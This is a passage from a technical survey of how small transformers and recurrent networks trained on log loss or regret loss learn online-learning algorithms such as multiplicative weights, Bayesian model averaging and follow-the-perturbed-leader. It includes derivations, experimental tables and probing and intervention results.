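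In such a scheme the prompt alone determines which algorithm runs, so its writer must choose the algorithm and encode its parameters in a form that the fixed weights can use. An ordinary user's prompt contains examples or instructions, not encoded parameters. The networks of Bai and colleagues select an algorithm using ordinary labelled examples, though only from a list that the designer built in.

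A construction proves only that a transformer can implement an algorithm, and transformers can implement so many that this hardly narrows down what a trained one does. The negative results narrow it further, because a single softmax head that cannot represent the SARSA update will not learn it exactly, however much data it is trained on. Which of the algorithms it can represent a network learns depends on the training objective, the data and the optimiser.

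## What training objectives push attention to compute

Suppose a network must give a probability for each outcome, and training penalises it by the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Language models are trained in this way. If an outcome has the true distribution $P$ and the network forecasts $Q$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb E[-\ln Q(Y)] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

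The entropy $H(P)$ does not depend on the forecast, and the relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}$ is zero only if $Q = P$. A network therefore minimizes the loss by forecasting the true probability of each outcome given the input so far. The algorithm that produces those probabilities depends on the process that generates the outcomes.

### One hidden expert

Anand and colleagues describe a data source for which training pushes attention to compute multiplicative weights. In each round, expert $i$ announces a distribution $p_{i,t}$ over the outcomes. One of the $n$ experts is picked at random before the first round as the hidden expert, and every outcome is drawn from that expert's distribution. The advice must not reveal which expert is hidden.

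Let $w_{i,t}$ be the probability, given the history, that expert $i$ is the hidden one. The true probability of outcome $y$ is then the mixture

$$q_t(y) = \sum_i w_{i,t}\, p_{i,t}(y),$$

and once $y_t$ arrives, Bayes' rule updates the weights to

$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{w_{i,t}\, p_{i,t}(y_t)}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\, p_{j,t}(y_t)}.$$

Since $q_t$ is the true conditional distribution, it uniquely minimises the log loss. The update is multiplicative weights with a learning rate of one. It multiplies expert $i$'s weight by $e^{-\ell_{i,t}}$, where $\ell_{i,t} = -\ln p_{i,t}(y_t)$ is that expert's log loss, and then rescales the weights.

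Suppose the experts give yes-or-no advice and the outcome agrees with the hidden expert's prediction 80% of the time. An expert who was right gave the outcome a probability of 0.8 and one who was wrong gave it 0.2, so each mistake divides an expert's weight by four relative to an expert who was right. The learning rate is therefore $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ when loss is measured in mistakes. Three experts with 3, 4 and 6 mistakes get weights of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. If only the best of them predicts 1, the weighted vote is $\hat p = 0.79$, but the optimal forecast is $0.2 + 0.6\,\hat p \approx 0.67$, because even the hidden expert is wrong a fifth of the time. A softmax head can compute the vote, and a later layer has to shrink it towards ½.

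The regret bound takes one line. With equal starting weights, multiplying the forecasts $q_t(y_t)$ over all rounds makes the denominators of the updates cancel, so the learner's total log loss is

$$H_T = -\ln\Big(\frac1n \sum_i e^{-L_{i,T}}\Big) \;\le\; \min_i L_{i,T} + \ln n.$$

With four experts, the regret is at most 1.39 after any number of rounds. This holds for every sequence, even if there is no hidden expert.

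It holds only for log loss, however. If an adversary chooses the outcomes and the learner randomises according to $\hat p$, the Hedge bound on expected mistakes applies. At $\eta = \ln 4$, the bound on regret over 1,000 rounds is 174, compared with 26 at the best learning rate. Training on prediction loss fits the learning rate to the noise in the data, and that rate may be far from the one that protects against an adversary.

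Anand and colleagues also bound how far an imperfectly trained network's forecasts are from the ideal ones. If the network's total expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the relative entropies between the ideal forecasts and its own sum to at most $\varepsilon$ on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ over 200 rounds, the typical forecast is within about 0.016 of the ideal one. The bound covers only sequences like those in training, and it assumes the optimiser has already reached a low loss.

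They get a little closer to the optimiser with an identity for the gradient. Let $\lambda_i$ be the log-weights that the network holds in one round, so that $w = \text{softmax}(\lambda)$, and let $w^+$ be the weights after the Bayesian update. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda_i}\Big[-\ln \sum_j w_j\, p_j(y)\Big] = w_i - w_i^+ .$$

Gradient descent therefore raises the log-weights of exactly those experts whose posterior probability has risen, but its step differs in size from the multiplicative-weights update. If two experts have equal weights and gave the outcome probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the updated weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the gradient of the loss is (−0.3, 0.3). A gradient step of size one widens the gap between their log-weights by 0.6, while multiplicative weights widens it by 1.39. Training also changes the log-weights in a given round only indirectly, through the network's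 parameters. So the identity gives the direction of the training signal but doesn't prove that training arrives at the algorithm.

### Hypotheses as experts

The experts in this theorem can also be hypotheses about the task, each with its own forecast, in which case the mixture $q_t$ is called Bayesian model averaging. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) argues that in-context learning implicitly performs this averaging and that attention approximates it.

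The paper's main example is a linear task in which each value is a hidden matrix times its key, plus noise. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, averaging over all possible matrices amounts to ridge regression. The paper builds this into a variant of attention that estimates the matrix and then applies it to the query. It proves that ordinary softmax attention coincides with this variant as the sequence length goes to infinity.

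The two can agree when the keys are standard Gaussian. A key $k$ then has density proportional to $e^{-\|k\|^2/2}$, and multiplying by the softmax weight $e^{k\cdot q}$ turns this into a Gaussian centred on the query $q$. The weighted average of the keys is therefore $q$, and the weighted average of the values is the hidden matrix times $q$, which is the right answer.

But the weights are so uneven that $n$ examples count as only about $n\,e^{-\|q\|^2}$ equally weighted ones. In 20 dimensions a typical query has $\|q\|^2 = 20$, so the head would need roughly 500 million examples to do as well as a plain average over a single example. A result about infinite sequences is therefore weak evidence about prompts of ordinary length.

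Later work compares attention directly with the Bayes predictor. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) considers networks whose heads can read only the last $L$ tokens. With $D$ layers, at most $1 + D(L-1)$ tokens can influence a prediction, which is 99 tokens for two layers and $L = 50$. The paper proves that, for fixed $D$, $L$ must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$ to keep the regret of order $\sqrt T$ over an effective horizon $T$. Roughly, an estimate from $m$ observations has a squared error of about $1/m$ in every round, which adds up to $T/m$ over $T$ rounds. This total is at most $\sqrt T$ only if $m$ is at least $\sqrt T$.

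The argument depends only on which tokens can affect the prediction, so it applies to both softmax and linear attention. The limit does not apply when there is a latent context token, because that token carries the totals from all earlier rounds.

### Experts who err independently

In the hidden-expert model, only one adviser knows anything about the outcome. More often several do, and then the same log loss favours a different rule. Suppose each outcome is a fair coin flip, and expert $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule,

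$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = \sum_i (2x_i - 1)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i},$$

where $x_i$ is expert $i$'s prediction. Each expert adds the log-odds of its accuracy if it predicts 1 and subtracts them if it predicts 0. The table compares this with multiplicative weights at $\eta = 0.1$, after 200 rounds in which each expert made the expected number of mistakes.

| Expert | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
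| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Log-odds weight | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0.41 | −2.94 |
| Mistakes in 200 rounds | 20 | 80 | 80 | 190 |
| Multiplicative weight | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| Prediction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Expert D is wrong 95% of the time, which makes D the most informative of the four. Its prediction of 1 is strong evidence for 0. The log-odds add up to −1.56, so the probability of 1 is 17%, while multiplicative weights puts 99.5% on 1. No choice of $\eta$ can correct this, because each expert's weight is an exponential and so is never negative.

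With these accuracies, the log-odds vote is right 95.1% of the time, while multiplicative weights settles on A, who is right 90% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds the log-odds vote would have a regret of about −51, so low regret against the best single expert is a modest standard on data like these.

The learner doesn't need to know the accuracies. If every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, it can estimate expert $i$'s accuracy in round $t$ as $(t - L_i)/(t+1)$, where $L_i$ is the number of mistakes the expert made before round $t$. Using these estimates in the formula gives the exact Bayes predictor. For D after 200 rounds, the estimate is 0.054 and the weight is −2.85.

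The log-odds vote is also a Bayesian mixture in which each "expert" is a hypothesis about all four accuracies. Multiplicative weights still applies, but it reweights these hypotheses instead of the advisers.

The weighted sum in the log-odds rule has the form of linear attention, with log-odds as scores and values of 1 and −1, followed by a function that turns log-odds into a probability. Attention heads return averages, which is a handicap for running Hedge but not for this rule, because log-odds depend on the *share* of rounds in which an expert was wrong. When Anand and colleagues trained a small transformer on experts of this kind, its votes were closer to those of the log-odds rule than to those of multiplicative weights.

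### Learning to name the best action

Training on a prediction loss can also lead to a no-regret algorithm even when no expert forecasts the outcome. Park and colleagues imagine training text in which a record of noisy losses is followed by the best action. In their example, a log of a user's clicks on three movies comes before the user's answer to a survey about their favourite.

Suppose each action has a hidden true loss, each recorded loss is the true loss plus Gaussian noise, and the label is the action with the lowest true loss. A network that minimises the log loss on these labels outputs the probability that each action is the best. With a Gaussian prior, this equals the probability that the action has the lowest total after Gaussian noise is added to every action's total recorded loss. The standard deviation of this added noise grows like $\sqrt t$.

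Adding noise to the totals and then copying the leader is a known algorithm called follow-the-perturbed-leader. Park and colleagues prove that an ideally trained network is then no-regret even on arbitrary bounded losses, although its training data contained no adversary. As with Hedge, a small change in the totals changes the action probabilities only slightly.

The result depends on labels for the best action. These labels are often unavailable or wrong, so Park and colleagues also propose training directly on regret.

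### Regret as a training loss

Computing regret requires no labels, only the network's decisions and the losses that followed. Ideally, training would minimise the largest regret over all bounded loss sequences. That maximum is hard to compute and not always differentiable, so Park and colleagues sample $N$ loss sequences and take a weighted average of a function $h(R)$ of the regret on each, with weights such as $e^{kR}$. As $k$ and $N$ grow, the sequence with the highest regret dominates the average, which approaches $h$ of the worst-case regret. With enough training samples, minimising this loss then yields a worst-case regret close to the lowest that the architecture allows.

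No one can train with infinite $k$ and $N$. Park and colleagues' exact result about attention uses $N = 1$, where the weight cancels, and $h(R) = R^2$. The objective is then the expected squared regret on random losses, which is quite far from a worst case.

In this result, the learner's decision is a vector $\pi$ inside a ball, and its loss is the dot product $\ell\cdot\pi$. The distribution of the loss vector $\ell$ is symmetric about zero, and the network is a single linear attention layer. Park and colleagues prove that every global minimum of the training objective gives the same output, a fixed matrix times the sum of past loss vectors. If the components of $\ell$ are uncorrelated, projecting this output onto the ball gives FTRL with a penalty on squared length. The theorem is strong because it rules out any better setting of the layer's parameters.

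However, the projection is applied only after training. For standard Gaussian losses in $d$ dimensions and a ball of radius 1, the layer multiplies the sum of the losses by roughly $-1/\sqrt{Td}$. With $T = 1000$ and $d = 2$, a total loss of −60 in one component gives an output of 1.34, which is outside the ball. The training loss is computed on this unprojected output, so it is not the regret of the projected policy that would be used later. A ball is also the wrong decision set for expert advice, where the decision is a list of probabilities.

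### Hedge as a stationary point

Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, put the missing step inside the training objective. Their layer chooses a distribution over $d$ actions:

$$\pi_t = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{s<t} (V\ell_s + c)\,(1 + a\cdot \ell_s)\Big),$$

where $\ell_s$ lists the losses of all actions in round $s$, and training sets the matrix $V$ and the vectors $a$ and $c$.

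The softmax here acts on the output, over the actions. The attention itself is linear. Its items are past rounds, and round $s$ has score $1 + a\cdot\ell_s$. In the head that matches multiplicative weights, by contrast, the items are experts and the softmax sets the attention weights.

Now set $V = -kI$, $a = 0$ and all entries of $c$ equal. Every past round gets a score of 1, so the layer simply adds up the losses. Since $c$ adds the same constant to every total, it drops out of the softmax, and

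$$\pi_t = \text{softmax}(-k\,S_{t-1}), \qquad S_{t-1} = \sum_{s<t}\ell_s .$$

This is Hedge with a learning rate of $k$, or FTRL with an entropy penalty. Game theorists call it smoothed fictitious play. Park and Ozdaglar prove that when the training losses are independent standard Gaussians, some $k$ of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, makes this setting a stationary point of the expected squared regret, meaning that all the first derivatives are zero.

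With three actions and $k = 0.4456$, total losses of −2, 0 and 1 give exponentials of 2.44, 1 and 0.64, which normalize to a policy of (0.60, 0.25, 0.16). If the next losses are 1, −1 and 0, the learner loses about 0.35 in that round. The totals become −1, −1 and 1, and the policy moves to (0.41, 0.41, 0.17).

It may seem odd that training on pure noise teaches anything. No action in the training data is better than any other, and every policy has an expected loss of zero. Park and Ozdaglar show that the expected regret is the same for every $k$, so training on plain regret would give no signal about $k$ at all. Squaring the regret changes this. Their formula for the derivative comes from an identity that holds for any policy based on past losses:

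$$\mathbb E[R_T^2] = \text{constant} + \sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb E\,\|\pi_t - e_J\|^2 ,$$

where $J$ is the action that finishes with the lowest total and $e_J$ is the vector with a 1 for that action and 0 elsewhere. Minimising squared regret on this data is therefore the same as forecasting which action will finish first, with squared error as the score. The current leader is more likely to finish first, even if it leads only by luck, so it pays to shift some probability towards it.

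### The proof and its limits

The proof covers the three groups of parameters in turn. For $c$, the actions are interchangeable, so the derivative is the same for every entry. Shifting all entries of $c$ together doesn't change the policy, so these derivatives sum to zero and each one is zero.

For $a$, symmetry again makes all the derivatives equal. Their sum turns out to be an average of terms that each contain one round's mean loss across the actions. That mean affects neither the policy nor the regret, and it is as often positive as negative, so the average is zero. (Park and Ozdaglar flip the sign of whole loss vectors at this step, which is a loose argument for three or more actions, but the conclusion is correct.)

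For $V$, symmetry makes every derivative zero except possibly the one with respect to $k$. When $k$ is well below $1/\sqrt{Td}$, the policy responds too weakly, and raising $k$ lowers the loss. When $k$ is around $1/\sqrt T$ times a logarithmic factor, the policy responds too strongly, and raising $k$ increases the loss, so the derivative is zero somewhere in between.

Proving that a point is stationary is much weaker than proving that it is the global minimum on the ball. A stationary point has zero slope in every direction, so it can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. Park and Ozdaglar prove that their point is a local minimum if only $k$ can vary. They don't rule out that changing $V$ or $a$ in some other way would lower the loss.

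A useless policy can also be a stationary point. The full layer has separate value, key and query matrices, and its output is a sum of products of their entries. If all the parameters are zero, the policy is uniform and every first derivative is zero, because differentiating a product by one entry leaves the other entries as factors, and they are zero. Even a proof that Hedge was the global minimum would not show that gradient descent reaches it from a random start.

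The identity also shows that Hedge is not optimal for this objective. An unrestricted network would minimise the objective by assigning each action the true probability, given the losses so far, that it will finish with the lowest total loss. Because the remaining losses are Gaussian, this policy is follow-the-perturbed-leader with noise variance equal to the number of rounds left.

For two actions, this policy is close to Hedge with a learning rate of $1.2/\sqrt m$ when $m$ rounds remain. In a game of 20 rounds, the rate rises from about 0.27 at the start to 1.2 in the last round, because an action that is ahead late in the game has little time to lose its lead. Seldin's schedule for an unknown horizon instead lowers the rate over time. A layer with a single fixed $k$ can only compromise between early and late rounds, so training a more flexible network on this objective might well lead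 away from Hedge.

### Training from random parameters

Park and Ozdaglar then tested whether training reaches the Hedge-like setting. They trained the one-layer model on squared regret with three actions and 20 rounds, from three random starting points and without showing it any FTRL decisions. For each trained model, they found the learning rate at which Hedge best matched its policies on 4,096 new Gaussian sequences. The fitted rate was 0.4456, with a standard deviation of 0.0046 across the three runs. On average, moving only 2.71% of the probability between actions would turn the model's policy into the fitted Hedge policy.

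This is good evidence that training can find the setting, at least at this size. But the model has only 15 parameters, and whenever $a = 0$ its policy is a softmax of some linear function of the total losses. Training had to find parameters that weight all rounds equally and make each action's score depend on its own losses, but the sums and the exponential were built into the architecture. Being close to Hedge on average over Gaussian sequences also does not give the trained model Hedge's worst-case guarantee. With losses between 0 and 1, an error of 2.7% in every round could increase the total loss over 1,000 rounds by up to 27, which is as much as the Hedge bound for four experts.

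Park and Ozdaglar also trained ordinary softmax transformers with two and four layers on the same noise, then tested them on sequences in which some actions really were better. After 20 rounds, the regret was 4.38 for two layers and 4.32 for four, compared with 7.02 for choosing at random. So the deeper models learned to follow good actions even though no action was really better in the training data. Park and Ozdaglar did not compare these policies with FTRL, and many other adaptive rules would also do better than chance.

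The training distribution also affects what models learn from regret loss. When Park and colleagues trained models on losses with a linear trend, both one-layer and deeper models had lower regret than FTRL on such sequences. A trend makes the next loss partly predictable, and FTRL does not use this.

Regret also matters in games, where each player's losses depend on what the others do. If all players have low regret, their average joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. Park and Ozdaglar had trained models play a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes and measured how much a player could still gain by such a switch.

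| Policy | Possible gain after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0.111 |
| One layer | 0.083 |
| Two layers | 0.047 |
| Four layers | 0.065 |

All three models got closer to equilibrium than uniform play, but none had reached it after 20 rounds, and four layers did no better than two.

### Swap regret

Ordinary regret misses some avoidable mistakes. Suppose a learner plays action A for five rounds and then action B for five. In each of the first five rounds, A, B and C lose 0.5, 1 and 0. In each of the last five, they lose 1, 0.5 and 1. The learner and C, the best fixed action, both lose 5 in total, so the regret is zero. Yet playing C whenever it played A would have saved the learner 2.5. *Swap regret* counts this saving because it compares the learner with the best rule of the form "whenever you played this action, play that one instead".

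A classic algorithm by Blum and Mansour keeps swap regret low by running one ordinary no-regret learner for each action. In every round, learner $i$ proposes a distribution $p_i$ over the actions. The algorithm then finds a distribution $\pi$ that satisfies

$$\pi = \sum_i \pi_i\, p_i .$$

With two actions and proposals of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), the solution is $\pi = (0.75, 0.25)$. Playing $\pi$ is the same as picking a learner with these probabilities and following its proposal. Each learner can therefore handle one action. Learner $i$ receives the losses multiplied by $\pi_i$, and the total swap regret is at most the sum of the learners' ordinary regrets.

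Park and Ozdaglar turn this into an attention layer with one linear head per action. Each head takes the losses multiplied by every $\pi_i$ as input, a softmax turns its output into a proposal, and a final step solves for $\pi$ by repeated multiplication. They prove that the squared swap-regret loss has a stationary point at which head $i$ runs Hedge using only its own losses. The scale of $k$ is the same as before because, in their training data, the heads receive independent losses and the average regret of each head doesn't depend on $k$. The derivative with respect to $k$ is therefore $d$ times the derivative for a single head.

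This design has much of the Blum–Mansour algorithm built in. The designers chose the number of heads and the equation for $\pi$, and standard transformers have no layer that solves such an equation. Training has to find which losses each head should use and how strongly they should affect its output.

If all players have low swap regret, their average play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a stricter condition, under which no player could gain even by switching actions according to a rule that depends on the action they were about to play. In the same rock–paper–scissors game, a player could gain 0.063 by replacing one action with another under the trained heads, compared with 0.111 under uniform play and 0.062 under the classical algorithm. The possible gain under the trained heads rose to 0.096 when a player could replace all their actions at once.

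These numbers depend on a correction made after training. The heads received full-size losses during training, but in play each head receives losses multiplied by $\pi_i$, which is about a third with three actions. Park and Ozdaglar therefore multiplied the learned matrices by three. Without this correction, the possible gain from replacing one action was 0.097, not much better than uniform play.

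## Small transformers trained to follow experts

The theorems about training objectives describe ideal predictors, and the one-layer model that Park and Ozdaglar trained on regret could do little more than add up past losses. Anand and colleagues used a small transformer that was much less constrained. They trained it only to forecast outcomes, then examined what information it had stored about the experts and whether it used that information.

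### The task and the two models

The network has two layers with four heads each, vectors of 64 entries and 126,000 parameters. In each round it reads the same 20 tokens as the hand-built network does for four experts. At the end of the round it adds a learned function of its final vector $h$ to the latent context token $c$:

$$c \leftarrow c + W h + b.$$

Attention operates only within each round, so an expert's record can affect a later forecast only through $c$. This makes the network unlike an ordinary language model, which can attend to earlier input, but it makes the experiment easy to interpret.

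Each training sequence has four experts at fixed positions. Their accuracies are drawn independently between 0.3 and 0.9 and stay fixed for the whole sequence. The outcome is a fair coin flip, and each expert is right with its own probability, independently of the others. About a third of the experts are therefore worse than chance, and a good learner should predict the opposite of their advice.

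The training loss is the log loss of the forecast at the prediction query. There are no training targets for which expert is best or what to write into $c$. The network can learn to store useful information in $c$ only through gradients that flow back from later forecasts through the chain of states. To make this easier, Anand and colleagues started with sequences of 5 rounds and lengthened them in 16 stages to 200. They drew 20,000 new sequences for every pass, so the network could not memorise them. They trained two copies from different random seeds.

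They also trained a discrete model whose state is a single token from a vocabulary of 311. Instead of adding to $c$, this model replaces it after every round with the embedding of the chosen token. A hard choice between tokens has no useful gradient, so during training they used the standard method of sampling the token with randomness that decreased over time and treating the choice as smooth when computing gradients. The two models are otherwise identical.

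### Fewer mistakes than the best expert

The table shows average regret, in mistakes, on 100 new sequences of each length. The figures for the two transformers are averages over both seeds.

| | 100 rounds | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous state | 0.4 | −1.4 | −7.0 | −21.1 |
| Discrete state | 12.6 | 25.8 | 61.8 | 146.1 |
| Multiplicative weights | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Bayes predictor | 0.1 | −2.1 | −10.5 | −27.9 |
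| Simple majority vote | 12.9 | 26.1 | 62.4 | 144.1 |

The discrete model did no better than a majority vote that ignores all feedback. The continuous model made about 21 fewer mistakes than the best single expert over 1,000 rounds, five times the length of the longest training sequence. Its input did not include the round number, so it cannot have learned a separate procedure for each of the 200 rounds in that sequence.

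Negative regret is possible because independent experts make different mistakes. Take three experts who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

Over 1,000 rounds, the majority makes about 216 mistakes. Each expert makes about 300, and the luckiest of the three makes about 288, so the majority's regret is roughly −72.

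The gains in the experiment are smaller because the experts are usually less evenly matched. Four accuracies drawn between 0.3 and 0.9 are typically near 0.78, 0.66, 0.54 and 0.42. The log-odds rule, which is optimal for independent experts, gives the best of these experts a weight of 1.27. The other three have a combined weight of 1.15, even when the worst one's advice is reversed. In this case they can never outvote the best expert, so the rule follows that expert. The average of −27.9 must come mostly from sequences with several good experts, or with one who is reliably wrong.

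Multiplicative weights has a regret of 4.9 because it gradually moves all its weight to the leader. Its learning rate here, $\sqrt{(\ln n)/T}$, is about a third of the rate that minimises the Hedge bound. This probably matters little, since the hand-designed 12-bit version did hardly any better with a tuned rate.

The trained network's regret is much closer to the Bayes predictor's than to that of multiplicative weights. Individual decisions show the same pattern. The Bayes predictor and a simple majority disagree in 32% of rounds. In those rounds, the two copies of the continuous model matched the Bayes predictor 85% and 96% of the time, while the copies of the discrete model matched it 47% and 46% of the time.

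### Reading the state

Good forecasts on new sequences show that the network uses feedback, but they don't show what it stores. Anand and colleagues therefore fitted a separate linear probe for each expert to the latent context token. Each probe was trained to predict that expert's total loss minus the average total loss of the four experts. These centred totals are enough to run multiplicative weights.

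They fitted the probes on rounds 5–95 of half of 1,200 sequences and tested them on the other half. On rounds 31–95, $R^2$, the share of the variation that a probe explains, was 1.00. It was still 0.99–1.00 on rounds 201–400, which were not used to train the probes or the network. No probe could recover the totals from the discrete model, where $R^2$ was 0.00.

A network could also have kept a fading average, in which recent losses count more. To test for this, they fitted the equation

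$$\hat s_t = \rho\,\hat s_{t-1} + k\,\bar\ell_t + \text{constant},$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the decoded total and $\bar\ell_t$ the latest centred loss. The retention $\rho$ came out at 1.000 for both seeds. With a retention of 0.99, a loss from 200 rounds ago would count for only 13% as much as a new one, so the network really does keep totals.

A linear probe for the experts' log-odds, which the optimal vote uses, had an $R^2$ of 0.90 on rounds 31–95 but did worse than a constant guess on later rounds. Log-odds are a nonlinear function of the mistake counts, so a linear map that fits them over one range of counts fits poorly over another. The simplest explanation is that the network stores the counts and converts them into votes when it reads them.

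The attention patterns are also consistent with this. At the prediction query, the first layer attends mostly to the experts' predictions, and one head attends to the latent context token. At the update query, the first layer attends to the loss tokens. The hand-built network needs all of these inputs too, but this is weaker evidence because almost any sensible algorithm would need them.

### Changing the state

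To test whether the stored losses affect the network's decisions, Anand and colleagues ran it for 50 rounds on each of two sequences, A and B, which had different best experts. They then continued B from A's latent context token. If the token guides the network's decisions, the network should now follow A's best expert instead of B's.

In rounds where the two best experts disagreed, the two copies followed A's best expert 92% and 93% of the time when B continued from A's state, compared with 6% and 7% when B continued from its own. The discrete model followed A's best expert 44–49% of the time with either state.

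After 20 further rounds of B, the continuous copies still followed A's expert 74% and 80% of the time. A running total should behave roughly this way. If A's best expert led B's by 10 losses after the first 50 rounds, and B's best expert then gained 0.2 per round, the lead would still be 6 after 20 more rounds. This result would be hard to explain if the network relied mainly on recent rounds.

The swap rules out an unused record, but it replaces all 64 entries of the vector at once, so it cannot show that the decoded losses are the part that matters. A second intervention was more specific. At round 80, Anand and colleagues shifted the state along the probe's direction for more loss by expert $i$ and recorded how often the next decision agreed with that expert, using only rounds in which the expert disagreed with most of the others. As the shift increased, the share fell from 61% to 27%.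 Random shifts of the same size left it at 42–43%. (That is presumably also the rate without any shift, in which case the 61% comes from shifts the other way, which take loss away from the expert.)

The random shifts serve as a control, because a large enough disturbance might change a network's decisions whatever its direction. Only shifts along the loss direction had a consistent effect, and it had the right sign. The test does not compare the size of the effect with what a particular algorithm predicts for that amount of extra loss, so it is much stronger evidence that the network votes according to stored losses than that it uses any particular formula.

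### From totals to votes

The log-odds rule needs more than the centred totals. Suppose four experts have made 10, 20, 30 and 40 mistakes after 100 rounds in one sequence, and 40, 50, 60 and 70 in another. The centred totals are −15, −5, 5 and 15 in both sequences, so multiplicative weights gives the experts the same weights. But in the first sequence all four experts deserve some trust, whereas in the second the last two are worse than chance and the learner should reverse their advice.

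To distinguish these cases, the network also needs the overall level of mistakes and the number of rounds. It could get the number of rounds from the vector $b$, which it adds to the state after every round. LayerNorm, the rescaling step that the hand-built network leaves out, could help. If the state contains both the losses and the number of rounds, dividing the state by its length turns the losses into the approximate error rates that the rule needs. This mechanism is speculative, but it would explain how a network with LayerNorm can do so well after 1,000 rounds.

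The network differs most clearly from multiplicative weights when one expert is nearly always wrong. Anand and colleagues tested both on 100-round sequences with one expert who was right less than 10% of the time, one who was right 60–70% of the time and two who were close to guessing. Multiplicative weights got 60.2% of the outcomes right. The network got 81.6%, so it must have reversed the bad expert's advice, as it had to do in milder cases during training. On sequences with one clearly dominant expert, the two were almost equally accurate, with 93.4% for the network and 93.6% for multiplicative weights.

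The Bayes predictor scored 93.5% with the misleading expert, well above the network. It gives equal prior probability to every accuracy between 0 and 1, but no expert in training had an accuracy below 0.3, so it does not exactly minimise the training loss, contrary to what Anand and colleagues say. The ideal predictor for the training data would never estimate an expert's accuracy at less than 0.3, so a bad expert's log-odds weight could go no lower than $\ln(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$. Experts who are right 65% and 60% of the time have weights of 0.62 and 0.41, so together they could outvote even an expert who had been wrong in every round.

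Part of the network's shortfall may therefore be correct behaviour for the data it was trained on. Because real training only approximates the ideal predictor, *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) proposes a sampling method for inferring which prior assumptions a trained transformer has learned. A test of this kind could show whether the expert-prediction network has learned a prior that restricts accuracies to between 0.3 and 0.9 or a looser one.

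Among 14 further kinds of sequence, the network had lower regret than multiplicative weights on those where accuracies drifted, where the best expert changed every 10, 25 or 50 rounds, and where one expert dominated or the accuracies were widely spread. This advantage probably came from combining several experts instead of relying on one that had done best in the past. Forgetting can't explain the results on changing sequences, since the network's retention is 1.

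The network had higher regret than multiplicative weights when the experts had similar accuracies or made correlated errors. If three experts copy the same source, a rule that assumes they are independent counts one opinion three times. The training data contained no experts with correlated errors, so the network was not trained to discount agreement between them.

### Is the discrete model short of memory?

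The discrete model may have failed because its state is too small. One token from a vocabulary of 311 carries 8.3 bits, while the continuous state is 64 numbers, which take up 2,048 bits of memory. Anand and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

The first change was to give the discrete model more tokens. With 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, or up to 132 bits, its regret after 1,000 rounds stayed between 141 and 148, close to majority voting's 144. Yet the hand-designed state that matched multiplicative weights needs only 12 bits. An 8-bit version, which stops counting when an expert is three losses behind the leader, has a regret of 14.6, and its 256 possible states would have fit in even the single token.

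They then cut the continuous model's memory to 80 bits by keeping only the eight directions in which its state varied most and rounding each coordinate to 10 bits after every round. Its regret was −20.5, almost the same as at full precision. The largest discrete model has more than 80 bits but fails to use them, so its problem is not a lack of capacity.

The remaining possible explanation is difficulty in training. Each small change to the parameters can make a continuous total slightly more useful, but a token-based counter has to move from one token to exactly the right next one, and a partly correct counter may not improve the forecasts at all. Random sampling during training probably made this worse by corrupting the record passed between rounds. Once the network had learned to ignore an unreliable state, further training would have done little to improve that state.

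But the two models also differ in how they update their state. The continuous model adds to its state, so the old record survives unless the network cancels it. The discrete model overwrites its state and has to copy the record correctly every time. Anand and colleagues also trained a continuous model that overwrites, and it was unstable. After 1,000 rounds, one seed had a regret of 15.9 and the other had 137.5, close to that of majority voting. A continuous state is therefore not enough for reliable learning with this training recipe, and adding to the state seems to account for a good part of the main model's success. The experiment didn't include a discrete model whose state persists by default, so we can't tell how much of the discrete model's failure comes from the tokens themselves.

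Two older kinds of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM, did better than the transformer. Both process a sequence with a continuous state and learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept. Anand and colleagues gave each of them 64 numbers of state and the same training data and curriculum. After 1,000 rounds, the GRU's regret was −26.7 and the LSTM's was −23.9, compared with −21.1 for the transformer. The GRU came very close to the Bayes predictor's −27.9.

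This supports the view that training is the obstacle for the discrete model, because several continuous networks learn to keep a record from the same outcomes. It also weakens the case for attention, because the GRU has no attention heads and still learns to weigh experts by their records without the softmax formula that resembles Hedge. Even in the transformer, the additive write carries the record across rounds, while attention only works within a round.

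### Similar experiments with other networks

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) offer a reason why recurrent networks do well here. They trained several kinds of network on tasks whose exact Bayesian answers they could calculate. In one task, a hidden rule matches 20 inputs to 20 outputs, one to one. The network sees some of the pairs and must give the probability of each possible next output. After five pairs, each of the 15 remaining outputs has probability 1/15.

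There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible rules and training used only 100,000 sequences, so memorising the training sequences would not help. Each rule acts like an expert that is eliminated after a single mistake, which amounts to multiplicative weights with an infinite learning rate. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters came very close to the correct probabilities on new inputs, with an average relative entropy of 0.0008 between them and its forecasts.

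Agarwal and colleagues found that LSTMs could also handle tasks in which a fixed set of running statistics captures the evidence, but failed when they had to look up an arbitrary earlier item. Given 16 pairs of symbols and asked for the partner of one of them, a transformer was right every time and an LSTM 0.5% of the time, no better than chance. Mamba, a newer recurrent design, reached 97.8% after longer training.

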